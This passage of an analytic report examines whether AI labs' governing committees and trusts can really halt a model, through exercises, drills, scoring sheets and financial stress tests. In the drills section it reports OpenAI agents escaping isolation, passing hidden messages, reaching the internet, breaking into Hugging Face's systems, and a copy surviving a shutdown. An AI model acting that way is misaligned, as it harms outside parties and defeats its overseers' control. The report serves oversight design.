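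If hackers can already use a rival's equally capable model, holding back Heron prevents less harm, and a member could have a good reason to change their vote. In this scenario, outside testers report that the rival's model is much worse at hacking, so its launch only makes the delay more expensive. If the committee votes to release Heron at this point, it has given in to commercial pressure.

FEMA's planners keep a master list of injects that gives each one's sender, recipient, message, expected response and objective. They also prepare contingency injects in case players don't respond as expected. For example, if the member at Fennick overlooks the engineer's email, a second engineer phones the chair at hour 10. If there is no order by hour 44, the facilitator hands the committee a finished one and asks the members to have it carried out. Either way, the players have missed a time limit,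 but the planners can still test the later steps.

The evidence at Fennick is deliberately ambiguous, but the rules of the exercise must be clear. Players should know, for example, whether they may phone the attorney general. Riecker, in *Build a Smart Exercise and Respond to the Unexpected*, advises planners to remove any doubt about the objectives and the rules by repeatedly asking how players might respond.

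NIST recommends two to four hours for senior people, so the facilitator has to compress 72 hours into an afternoon by skipping the nights and spending longer on the decisions. This makes it easy for players to underestimate how long things take. If someone says "we'd have a quorum by this evening", the facilitator should ask where each member is this weekend and which phone number would reach them. CISA's *Higher Education Active Threat CTEP Situation Manual* (2024) limits players to what they already have, which is a good rule here. The members should also write the order during the exercise, because people who say they would "pass a resolution" can take an hour to agree on its first sentence.

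### The scoring sheet

The planners set the time limits by working backwards from the release at hour 72. They want 12 hours to spare, so Fennick's supplier must confirm the stop by hour 60. The supplier needs 12 hours to withdraw a model, so it must have its instructions by hour 48. Staff may need 12 hours to check the order and pass it on, so the committee must adopt it by hour 36. The members need 12 hours before that to study the evidence, so the committee must have a quorum by hour 24. A meeting requires 12 hours' notice, so the chair has to know by hour 6 to leave some time to spare.

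| Measure | Limit | What the evaluator must see | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hour 6 | The chair has the engineer's message | Hour 3: pass |
| Quorum | Hour 24 | Three members at a meeting with valid notice | Hour 20: pass |
| Valid resolution | Hour 36 | A signed order that counsel accepts as binding | Hour 43: fail |
| Confirmed stop | Hour 60 | Confirmation from Fennick's engineers and from the supplier | Never: fail |
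| Order still stands | Hour 72 | The order is in force, or the committee lifted it because of new evidence about the danger | In force: pass |

In the example, the committee voted at hour 30, but its resolution only "recommended" a hold. Counsel noticed this at hour 43, and the members corrected the wording. Fennick's engineers stopped the release soon afterwards, but the supplier would take instructions only from three named executives, and none of them would sign. So customers could use Heron on Monday morning, even though the committee had kept to its decision all weekend.

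Three passes out of five is a failed override, since the model got out. The sheet is more useful than the overall result because it shows that this committee needs a better template for its orders and a change to one contract, rather than braver members.

### A second scenario, in which the alarm is false

A committee that halts everything could do well in the Fennick exercise. The second exercise therefore begins with almost the same message, but the right decision is to let the release go ahead.

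As before, the final version of Heron succeeded in 9 of 40 attempts, and the managers left this out of their report. This time the logs show that all nine successes came while the filter was off. The safety team has since repeated the test 200 times with the filter on, including attempts to get around it, and Heron succeeded three times (1.5%). If the true rate were above the 5% limit, three or fewer successes would occur less than 1% of the time. An outside laboratory has checked the logs. The new result was in an appendix to the report, which none of the members had read.

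The committee now faces pressure to act. At hour 14, a member threatens to resign unless the others order a halt. At hour 26, a letter arrives from 80 researchers who have heard about the first test but not the second. At hour 49, a reporter asks why the committee is ignoring a whistleblower. At hour 61, a rival postpones its own model "out of caution".

For the committee to pass, its chair must receive the message by hour 6, and a quorum must examine the logs and the appendix by hour 24. By hour 36 the committee must record a decision not to intervene, with reasons, and explain it to the engineer, who was right to raise the alarm. No halt may be in force at hour 72. The absence of a halt isn't enough to pass, because the release would also go ahead if the committee never met.

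A member who reads everything and still wants a delay may have a good argument. The evaluators should write it down, since the planners could be wrong about their own scenario.

The players mustn't know which kind of case they are getting. The planners can choose by tossing a coin before each exercise. They shouldn't promise one of each kind, because the players could then work out the second answer from the first. Two cases are also weak evidence, since a committee that guessed at random would get both right a quarter of the time.

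A board or trust can add cases quickly with what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call a decision game, a one- to two-hour session in which players read a short prompt, answer questions about it and explain their reasoning. If a session covers six one-page cases, a committee that decides each by coin toss has a 1 in 64 chance of getting them all right. Decision games test only the deciding step, but false alarms begin at that step.

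### The debrief and the after-action report

The facilitator holds a debrief, often called a hotwash, as soon as play ends. NIST's standard questions are what the players did well, where they need more training and what in the plan needs to change. For a guardian, it is more important to ask whether each member would really have voted as they did in the exercise, and what nearly changed their mind. Members should answer in writing before anyone speaks, because the others may adjust their opinions once the chair has given one.

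Feedback forms are a poor substitute for the scoring sheet. Domestic Preparedness, a publication for emergency managers, points out that FEMA's sample form asks for general opinions not directly tied to the exercise's objectives. A committee could miss every limit on the scoring sheet and still give the exercise the top rating for usefulness.

The evaluators then write the after-action report. FEMA separates what happened from why it happened, and keeps asking why until the answer is something that can be fixed. At Fennick, the supplier didn't withdraw Heron, because no authorised executive would sign. The committee's chair couldn't sign instead because the contract names only three executives. The chair was left out because whoever negotiated the contract had never heard of the committee. To fix this, Fennick's general counsel should get the chair added to the contract by 31 March, and the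 committee should ask the supplier on 1 April whose signature it will accept.

Every repair needs an owner and a deadline. Many of the owners will be managers, so the committee has to keep asking them about their progress. FEMA has senior leaders review the draft report and confirm its findings. At a lab, this would let managers soften criticism of themselves, so they should be able to correct facts in writing but not change the marks.

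NIST recommends repeating exercises periodically and after changes to the organisation. For a lab's board or trust, those changes should include any change of members. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, so an exercise from two years ago might have tested different people.

### How an exercise can give the wrong result

The easiest mistake is to write a scenario with an obvious answer. If the invented model has just helped terrorists make a weapon, any committee will stop it, so the exercise doesn't test the members' judgment. Planners can check the difficulty by showing the scenario's first page to ten people who won't be playing. If nearly all of them choose the same answer at once, the case is too easy. Ideally they disagree after the first page and mostly agree after reading the evidence.

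Players may also say what they think their employer wants to hear. A manager who knows that the board will read the report has an incentive to promise to obey a halt, even if they would resist a real one. Trustees may want to look decisive in front of each other. Exercise designers usually deal with this by promising what CISA calls a "no-fault environment", where nobody gets into trouble for a bad answer. That makes people more honest, but it also prevents the guardian from using the result to replace a weak member. Scoring the committee as a group seems the best compromise. An evaluator can also interview the managers one at a time and ask what they would do if they received a halt order they thought was wrong.

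The hardest problem is that saying no has no real consequences in a game. A member who votes to hold Heron doesn't lose a friend or get angry calls from investors, and no one has to replace the invented chief executive if they resign. This could make players too brave, but the teams in Intelligence Rising never delayed for safety, which suggests that players respond strongly to whatever the game rewards. A guardian's exercise therefore shouldn't have a winner, and the facilitator shouldn't hint that players are expected to call a halt.

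The planners can add some discomfort by having each member vote by name and then defend the vote face to face with the person playing the chief executive, preferably a former chief executive who can act furious convincingly. In the second session, the real chief executive could hear the members' reasons too. This pressure is still much milder than a real revolt by staff and investors, so a tester has to measure the strength of such a revolt separately.

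Bad results are therefore more believable than good ones. If committee members can't assemble a quorum for an exercise with a month's notice, they are unlikely to manage it in a real emergency, when some of the people they need may not answer their calls.

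## Live drills and small real uses of the power

The planners of the Fennick exercise invented the cloud supplier, so they knew it would take instructions from only three executives. At a real lab, perhaps nobody in the room would know about such a rule, and the players could finish the exercise without discovering it. They might find out within minutes if the committee's chair phoned the supplier and tried to stop something.

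### What only a live drill can show

A drill tests whether an organisation works the way people describe it from memory in a discussion. It may reveal that the emergency phone number belongs to someone who has left, or that a spam filter is catching the safety team's emails. Similarly, companies that back up their data every night sometimes don't discover that the copies are unreadable until they first try to restore one.

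FEMA uses "drill" to mean an exercise that checks a single operation. NIST advises organisations to test in conditions as close to normal work as possible. Its examples include timing a call tree, in which each person phones the next few on a list, and cutting the power to a system. US federal agencies also have time targets to drill against, since their continuity plans aim to restore essential functions within 12 hours and keep them going for up to 30 days.

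A drill can show whether a warning arrives and whether anyone carries out an order. It gives little evidence about judgment, because nobody has to decide anything difficult.

### Five drills and their measures

A trust or committee could run five drills in a year. The limits below are examples, and the guardian's chair should set the real ones before the first drill.

| Drill | What to measure | Example limit |
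|---|---|---|
| Call every member without warning | Time until enough members for a valid meeting have joined a call | 4 hours |
| Send a marked test report through the normal channels | Time until a member reads it, and any changes to its text | 24 hours, no changes |
| Order a harmless job stopped | Time from the signed order to the job's last activity in independent logs | 6 hours |
| Hire and pay a lawyer | Time until the lawyer gives advice, and the number of company staff who had to approve | 48 hours, nobody |
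| Decide with the chair absent | Time until the members record a valid decision | 48 hours |

The planners should call the members at a random hour, including nights and weekends. All four of Anthropic's trustees have had demanding careers elsewhere, and Kahn notes that Neil Buddy Shah still runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Richard Fontaine still runs a think tank. The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

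A single vacancy can make a trust much less likely to convene in time. Suppose a valid meeting needs three trustees, and each has an 80% chance of answering within four hours. With five trustees, the trust would reach three 94% of the time. With four, it would do so 82% of the time, so one vacancy triples the failure rate. Both figures would be lower on a public holiday, because several trustees would be away at once.

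**Sending a test report.** A test engineer reports a minor, invented problem the way engineers report real ones. The label marking it as a test goes at the end of the attachment, so that people who only forward the email don't treat it differently. The planners then compare the version that reaches the guardian with the original, because a manager might pass a warning on promptly but leave out its most important sentence.

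OpenAI had a real failure of this kind in 2026. Its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave each other messages and reach the internet. In July the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One team had noticed the messages and some of the internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July, more than five weeks later, didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. Those leaders worked at the same company as the team, and a part-time committee would be further removed from what staff notice.

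**Stopping a job.** The guardian signs an order to stop something harmless, such as an overnight test of an old model. An engineer's email isn't enough to confirm the stop. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that staff reported shutting down all work with the family of models involved by 23 July. Six days later they found another copy running and shut that down too.

The evaluator should check logs that the people stopping the job can't edit, such as the cloud provider's billing records. The planners could also start a second copy of the job under another team's account before the drill and see whether anyone finds it.

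OpenAI has since built a much faster switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system, announced in November 2026, that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of somebody with access deciding to stop the job. A drill should measure the time from when the committee signs its order. It should also include a copy of the model on a partner's platform, which a system for research infrastructure might not reach.

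**Hiring a lawyer.** The guardian asks a new law firm for two pages of advice on one real clause and pays the bill. Many large firms will have to refuse because they already work for the lab, its investors or its suppliers. It is better to learn that before a crisis. The evaluator also records who at the company found out.

Money is unlikely to be the problem at OpenAI, since the foundation's stake in the business is worth close to $200 billion. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, found no public evidence that the foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the business, and has asked whether the foundation's board has its own counsel. The company supplies the foundation with staff and resources under an unpublished agreement. If the company's finance department also pays the foundation's bills, managers could see the lawyer's name on an invoice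 before the committee has decided anything.

**Deciding without the chair.** The chair turns off their phone for two days, and the others must call a meeting and decide something real but small. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would be without its chair, Zico Kolter, who isn't a director of the business. Most of the foundation's other directors are, so the decision might fall entirely to people who also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trust would have three trustees left. If it needed all three for a valid meeting, and each again had an 80% chance of answering in time, it could hold one only 51% of the time.

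### Two delays at OpenAI that nobody resisted

Guardians have also used their powers on real models. On 12 May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, Kolter testified that the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He said that on many other occasions the committee had held up a release by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

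This is the best public evidence that a guardian at an AI lab has used its power successfully. Not For Private Gain, which considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, still marks OpenAI as compliant on this point. Kolter's mention of a "final review" also suggests that the committee routinely looks at models before release, which fits the view that it has to approve them.

However, the committee requested these delays rather than ordering them. Management may have agreed with the committee both times, or the delays may have been too short to be worth opposing. Outsiders don't know which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what changed in the meantime. A tester should ask for those facts, and especially for any document from before each request that shows when management wanted to release the model.

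Two successes would be weak evidence even if they were typical cases, because an override that failed 78% of the time would still succeed twice in a row about one time in 20. They probably weren't typical of the cases that matter, since overriding a release worth billions of dollars would presumably meet some resistance.

### What Anthropic's trustees did about Mythos

Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to organisations such as the US government, because the model was so good at finding security flaws. The Financial Times reported that the trustees had encouraged this limited release. In June 2026 the company opened access more widely, with safeguards, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026).

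If so, the trustees knew about an important decision early enough to comment on it, which is a good sign for the first of the five steps. It isn't evidence of an override, because there is no sign that management wanted to do anything else, and Anthropic had its own obvious reason to be careful with a model that could help hackers. The trustees' advice would be much stronger evidence of their influence if a dated plan showed that managers had intended a wide release and changed their minds after hearing it.

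A tester can learn just as much from the decision to widen access in June. If the trustees had thought limits were necessary in the spring, somebody should have told them what had changed and asked whether they still objected. If management consults the trust before imposing a popular restriction but not before lifting it, the trust has less influence than the first episode suggests.

### When OpenAI's committee learned about Hugging Face

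The Hugging Face incident was a harder test because it began with scattered warnings inside the company, and there was no release date to prompt a review. The dates below come from OpenAI's own accounts and Not For Private Gain.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What is public about the SSC |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Nothing |
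| 27 June | Responders link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test, but advise that stopping it "was not required" | Nothing |
| 5–7 July | Staff open a security incident, make repairs and resume testing | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI doesn't notice | Nothing |
| 20 July | Staff find evidence connecting OpenAI's agents to the break-in | Nothing |
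| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The SSC oversees the review and gets regular briefings |

The final row comes from OpenAI (2026), the statement announcing the company's involvement, which gives no date for the committee's first briefing. The committee might have heard about the message board in May, or it might have heard about everything on 20 July, about eight weeks after the first warning. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September that nobody outside the company knows whether it told the committee about the earlier failures. The mark for learning of the problem is therefore "unknown", as it was for the board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

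It is also unclear what the committee did once it knew. The July statement says that OpenAI was briefing the committee on new security controls and their effects, which suggests that staff had chosen the controls and were reporting back. In the August technical report, OpenAI describes the committee's role generally, as independent oversight by the foundation's board. Neither account says that the committee ordered anyone to stop anything.

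Even with better information, the SSC might not have been able to do much. The main cause was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the SSC's clearest power is to halt releases. To act on 27 June or 7 July, it would have had to argue that its authority also covered an internal test. A tester could settle this with little disruption by having the SSC order a pause in a minor internal test and seeing whether management disputes the committee's right to do so.

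### What has come out since September

Later disclosures have added much more information about the models than about the committee. OpenAI reported several other safety incidents in September, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under its new structure. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, including the AI evaluation organisation METR, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. These groups could give the SSC a second source of warnings if their terms allow them to contact it directly.

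Official investigators may learn more. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. They warn that talk of "rogue" agents can distract investigators from the decisions managers made. Such talk can also distract them from the guardian, because investigators who ask only how the agents escaped won't find out who told the committee, or when. California's attorney general is well placed to ask about this because he negotiated the committee's powers in 2025.

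Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR, and says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on handling information, and it has not linked the dismissals to METR or the incident.

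Whoever is right, the three warn in a joint letter that the firings have made colleagues afraid to speak up. A marked test report can't reveal this fear, because the engineer who sends it risks nothing. The guardian also needs an anonymous staff survey with a blunt question such as "Would you send the committee a warning that your manager wanted to keep quiet?" The guardian should also ask when the SSC heard about the dismissals, since a committee overseeing an investigation ought to know when the company fires two of the investigators.

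### Pauses that management chose

Both labs voluntarily stopped important work in 2026. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the incident, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

In November, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said that no incident had prompted it. The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research.

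These pauses are good evidence that a leading lab can stop expensive work and keep functioning. Before 2026, a manager could have told a guardian that a halt of several weeks was impossible, and that claim is now much harder to believe. But the pauses provide almost no evidence about whether a guardian could stop the same work against management's wishes. When the chief executive gives the order, engineers don't have to choose between two bosses, and nobody threatens to resign to bring the chief executive back.

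Management can also end a pause that it chose. Anthropic once agreed to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities, but it softened that commitment in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The trustees could use the November pause to test their power by asking now for a say in when training resumes. If the security work is unfinished in January, they could ask for one more week. Amodei's answer would reveal more about the trust's power than the six-week pause, which he chose himself.

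### Cost, fatigue and easy vetoes

The five drills would take only a few days of staff time, plus perhaps $10,000 for the lawyer, so managers would have little reason to object that they waste time. The guardian can also learn from stops that happen outside the drills. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The SSC could ask for the log of those pauses and check a few against independent records.

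Fatigue is a more serious problem. If a trust holds a surprise call every month and has one real emergency in five years, 60 of its 61 calls will be drills, and trustees will reasonably start to delay joining. With two drills a year, it would still be 10 out of 11. Holding fewer drills helps, but it is more important that trustees can't tell a drill from an emergency until they have joined the call and proved who they are. The planners should also track response times. If these get longer with each drill, the trust is holding too many drills.

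A committee's failure to stop even an old model's overnight test is very informative, because a committee that can't get a worthless job stopped in six hours won't do better when the job is valuable and managers want it to continue. The strongest objection to such easy drills is that a committee that passes them may still give in when the flagship product is at stake. This is largely right, because a harmless order creates no pressure to reverse it. A long record of smooth drills could therefore wrongly persuade regulators that the power works.

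US hospitals typically run their emergency generators for half an hour a month under a partial load. Because a short test can miss an engine that overheats, they also run them for up to four hours every three years. A guardian could likewise escalate its tests, from a one-day hold on an internal tool to a three-day hold on a paid feature and then a week's delay to a model that management is eager to release.

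The larger holds should be real decisions, made when the guardian has a doubt that a few days could resolve. Delaying a product just for practice would harm customers and give managers a fair complaint. Before each hold, management should write down what harm it expects the delay to cause and whether it objects. A hold that goes ahead over a written objection is better evidence that the safeguard works than any number of holds that nobody minded.

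## Measuring how much pressure an override can withstand

Nobody can safely rehearse a revolt by staff and investors, so a tester has to estimate how large a revolt an override could survive. Bank regulators have a similar problem, because they need to know before a severe recession which banks could get through it.

### How regulators test banks

A bank's capital is what its owners would have left if it sold everything and paid its debts. A bank with $100 of loans and $92 of debts has $8 of capital, so it fails if the loans lose more than 8% of their value.

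In late February 2009, during the financial crisis, US regulators began testing the 19 largest bank holding companies. Bernanke (2009), who then chaired the Federal Reserve and is now one of Anthropic's trustees, said in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* that the aim was to ensure the banks could absorb losses and stay well capitalised even if the economy worsened. The regulators worked out how much capital each bank would need to keep lending if the downturn was worse than expected (Federal Reserve (2009)). According to headlines from that May collected by the research blog beSpacific, losses could reach $599 billion, and ten of the banks needed about $75 billion more capital.

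*The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) explains that capital reassures a bank's depositors and creditors even before any losses arrive, and so gives them less reason to withdraw their money. Likewise, investors who know that a lab can afford a six-month halt have less to gain by threatening the lab. But in 2009 the US Treasury stood ready to supply capital that banks couldn't raise privately. A lab has no such backstop, so it has to make up any shortfall before a crisis.

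An ordinary stress test checks whether a bank would survive a particular bad event. A reverse stress test starts from failure and works back to the smallest pressure that would cause it. Britain's financial regulator began requiring reverse stress tests after the financial crisis, partly because banks had tended to choose disasters they could survive. An override fails if the guardian lifts a halt even though the evidence of danger hasn't changed.

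Large banks must also write resolution plans, often called living wills, which explain how they could close without bringing down other banks. Trading partners could cancel their contracts as soon as a bank failed, which would make the failure worse, so in 2014, 18 large banks agreed to wait before cancelling, usually up to two days. Even so, in 2016 US regulators found that five of the eight most important American banks had plans that weren't credible. A lab could write a similar plan for an override, naming who would run the company, which services would continue and which contracts could be cancelled. An outsider should assess the plan, since a first draft is likely to have gaps.

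The banks' method only partly carries over to labs. Most threats to a bank end up as a loss of money, so regulators can add them together. A lab also faces resignations and anger, which have no price. Time is a better common unit, so the tester estimates how many days each source of pressure would take to force a reversal.

### What to measure for each source

| Source | What to measure | How soon it could act |
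|---|---|---|
| Staff | Unvested shares, shares they can't sell yet, rivals' offers, and how many would leave | Days |
| Investors | Money they have promised but not paid, and the conditions attached | Days during a funding round, otherwise months |
| Suppliers | Minimum payments, loans, and the events that let a supplier suspend service | Weeks to months |
| Customers | Revenue from customers who are free to leave, and how much of it depends on the halted model | Weeks |
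| Governments | Revenue from public contracts, and legal powers to demand or forbid a release | Days to months |

Employees receive unvested shares only if they stay. This normally discourages them from leaving, but a rival can cancel that effect by offering to replace the shares. Employees who already own shares but can't yet sell them keep those shares if they quit, and lose money if a halt lowers the price. These shares therefore give them a reason to oppose the halt but no reason to stay. Anthropic's insiders have many such shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

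Government pressure is the hardest to measure because an official can apply it without using any formal power. A tester can at least list the contracts an agency could cancel and the laws it might cite. In the US, for example, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put certain government orders first.

### How long the money would last

Tidewell AI, a fictional lab, has $30 billion in cash, $5 billion in monthly revenue and $6 billion in monthly costs. It loses $1 billion a month, so its cash will last 30 months. In a crisis, the number of months its cash would last is the amount left after repaying any debt that lenders recall, divided by the new monthly loss.

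| What happens | Cash left | Monthly loss | Time until the cash runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | $30 billion | $1 billion | 30 months |
| An override cuts revenue by 30% | $30 billion | $2.5 billion | 12 months |
| The same, and a lender recalls $15 billion | $15 billion | $2.5 billion | 6 months |
| All revenue stops, but no lender recalls a loan | $30 billion | $6 billion | 5 months |
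| All revenue stops, and the lender recalls $15 billion | $15 billion | $6 billion | 2½ months |

The second row is already pessimistic for a halted release, because customers can keep using Tidewell's older models. Revenue would fall faster if the guardian withdrew a model that customers relied on.

The reverse test is to find what would empty the account within 30 days. With revenue down 30%, lenders would have to demand $27.5 billion at once to empty it. Financial pressure alone therefore can't force a reversal at Tidewell within weeks.

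Loan agreements often require a borrower to keep a minimum amount of cash. The 30% fall in revenue would empty Tidewell's account in twelve months, but if its minimum were $20 billion, it would reach that in four, and the lender could then demand repayment. Directors may also panic long before the company reaches any limit, especially if the chief financial officer is the only person showing them figures. The guardian should have its own copy of this table before a crisis.

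### Finding the share of staff whose departure would force a reversal

A supplier could force a reversal within days by switching off Tidewell's computers, and perhaps a government could do the same with an order. But suppliers usually need a contractual reason to suspend service, and governments usually need a legal one. Employees need no such reason to resign, and in November 2023 OpenAI's employees defeated its board just by threatening to.

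Tidewell has 3,000 employees, but most could be away for a month without endangering the company or the public. The tester lists the jobs that must continue during a 30-day halt and asks team leaders how many people each one needs. They may exaggerate, so it helps to check how many people kept each service going over the last winter holiday.

| Job | People | Needed for 30 days | Departures that would stop it |
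|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping existing models running | 60 | 36 | 25 (42%) |
| Protecting the systems from attack | 40 | 28 | 13 (33%) |
| Checking whether the halted model is dangerous | 25 | 20 | 6 (24%) |

These 125 people are Tidewell's key staff. If people leave all three teams at the same rate, the first job fails when 24% of them have gone. If everyone who leaves is on the checking team, six resignations, or about 5% of key staff, are enough. People tend to follow a leader they trust, so the second case is quite realistic. A letter with 2,000 signatures might matter less than whether one team leader plans to leave.

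Next, an outside firm surveys the key staff anonymously. It describes a three-month halt and the chief executive's resignation, and asks whether they would leave within 30 days. Suppose 10 of the 25 checkers say they would. Nobody knows how many people carry out such threats, because OpenAI's staff never had to. If half did, Tidewell would lose five checkers, which is too close to the six that would mean failure.

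The guardian might lift a halt before departures leave the lab unable to operate. To test this, each member of a five-person committee can privately write down what share of key staff would have to leave before they voted to lift it. If the answers are 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and "never", a majority would vote to lift the halt once 20% had left. The override fails at whichever limit comes first, so if the lab could withstand losing more than 20%, better staffing wouldn't help unless the third member also became willing to tolerate more departures.

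The survey can also help distinguish loyalty from financial motives, which are still disputed in OpenAI's case. A group of nonprofits and labour leaders argued in 2025 that employees had backed Sam Altman because of their financial stakes. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, said there was "zero support for that outrageous claim". Comparing signers with non-signers wouldn't settle the dispute, because only 23 people didn't sign.

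A tester can do better by randomly giving each employee one of two versions of the question. In one version, the company promises to buy employees' shares at the price before the halt. If 40% say they would leave without that promise and 25% with it, money accounts for roughly 15 percentage points, which the lab can address. The rest may come from loyalty to the chief executive or a belief that the guardian is wrong. Answers to hypothetical questions are only rough evidence, but they are better than a guess made during a revolt.

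Anthropic's employees would also have a formal say, because their votes can settle who holds one of the trust's four board seats, whereas OpenAI's staff could only threaten to leave. A vote might reduce the pressure by giving angry employees an alternative to resigning, and the trustees would learn how many people opposed them. Rijo adds that employees lose their voting stock if they join a competitor. But they could still threaten to leave to influence the vote.

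### Anthropic's bills and the suppliers who own its shares

Anthropic has far more cash than Tidewell. It had about $131 billion before its listing, according to Mowshowitz, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales in November, for a total of roughly $248 billion. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the 12 months after 30 September. Its costs other than computing come to about $31 billion a year, based on the third-quarter figures in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). At that combined rate, the money would last almost two and a half years without any revenue, or less if the bills keep growing.

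They probably will, since Anthropic's commitments total about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for computing. Much of this is fixed. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, lists minimum payments that Anthropic owes "regardless of actual usage":

- $44.9 billion to Microsoft by May 2033
- about $114.5 billion to Google by July 2033
- $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036

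A halt would reduce Anthropic's revenue without reducing these minimums. Customers can often cut their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). About 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Anthropic has been trying to move such customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments. These contracts would also protect an override, because those customers couldn't leave in the first month.

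Some suppliers have promised Anthropic money as well. Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more and could defer funding if Anthropic missed revenue targets. It then bought about $10 billion of shares alongside the public offering, which cut the remaining promise to $10 billion. Google can't withhold money it has already paid, so its leverage over a future halt fell by half. Amazon's further $15 billion depends on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes on, so delaying a model wouldn't necessarily put that money at risk.

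Notes that Anthropic issues to Broadcom in place of chip rent carry 13% interest instead of 9% if issued during what the contract calls a Breach Period. On $10 billion of notes, that adds $400 million a year, which Anthropic could afford. The tester should still find out whether a halt or a change of directors could start a Breach Period. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026).

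Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft all sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, and bought shares in the private sale in November. The shares carry no general vote, so these companies couldn't use them to remove the trustees. A halt might reduce both their sales to Anthropic and the value of their shares. But a supplier that cut Anthropic off would damage its own investment, which should make it hesitate. Zinner cautions that having contractual rights doesn't show that suppliers have used them to pressure Anthropic.

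SpaceXAI needs more attention because it is Elon Musk's AI business and competes with Anthropic. Anthropic expects to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. A cancellation would take effect too late to end a 30-day halt, but it could end a six-month halt if Anthropic had no replacement. The clause would also help the trustees if demand fell, because Anthropic could drop an expensive supplier.

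A halt could also frighten lenders. Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips*, described growing fear among them in October. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. Both can be right, because Anthropic can be rich while the companies building its data centres struggle to borrow. Cape Fear Advisors quotes Anthropic's warning that if those companies lose their financing, capacity might be late, cost more or never arrive. The trustees should therefore ask which suppliers depend on nervous lenders.

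### Conditions on OpenAI's funding

OpenAI's May 2025 letter gives the clearest public example of investors pressuring a mission guardian. OpenAI wrote that many potential investors had declined because of its unusual structure, and that the investments it did secure were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". Investment in OpenAI therefore depended on whether the nonprofit's board agreed to restructure.

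The board didn't concede everything. The nonprofit kept control, partly because two attorneys general insisted on it. OpenAI wrote the letter to persuade the attorney general to accept the restructuring, so it had a reason to stress how badly it needed the money. But it had no obvious reason to invent a condition that made its board look less free.

According to the same letter, OpenAI had warned earlier investors that its duty to the mission came before profit, and that it might never make a profit. Investors could evidently accept such a warning and still bargain for changes later. A tester shouldn't give a lab much credit for the warning unless the contracts also stop investors from withholding money during an override.

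Funding conditions matter most before the money is paid. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* announced $110 billion of new investment, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia, both of which supply OpenAI's computing. Amazon had paid its full share by the end of July, according to TMTPost's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, a Chinese report on Amazon's accounts. Amazon can therefore no longer threaten to withhold that money.

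By late October OpenAI was trying to raise more money, but had cut its target by $10 billion to about $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). If the Safety and Security Committee halted a model during such a round, investors could withdraw within days. Lenders had less power over OpenAI, at least in June, when it had no debt (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*). The committee should keep a calendar of funding rounds and employee share sales, because the same halt would meet more resistance in some weeks than in others.

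### Defences and what they cost

**Reserves.** Tidewell could set aside $15 billion that managers can't spend without the guardian's consent. If the money earns 4% while the lab pays 9% to borrow, holding the reserve costs $750 million a year. Managers will reasonably point out that this sum would pay for a lot of research, including safety research. Judging by its table, Tidewell doesn't seem to need a bigger reserve for a short halt.

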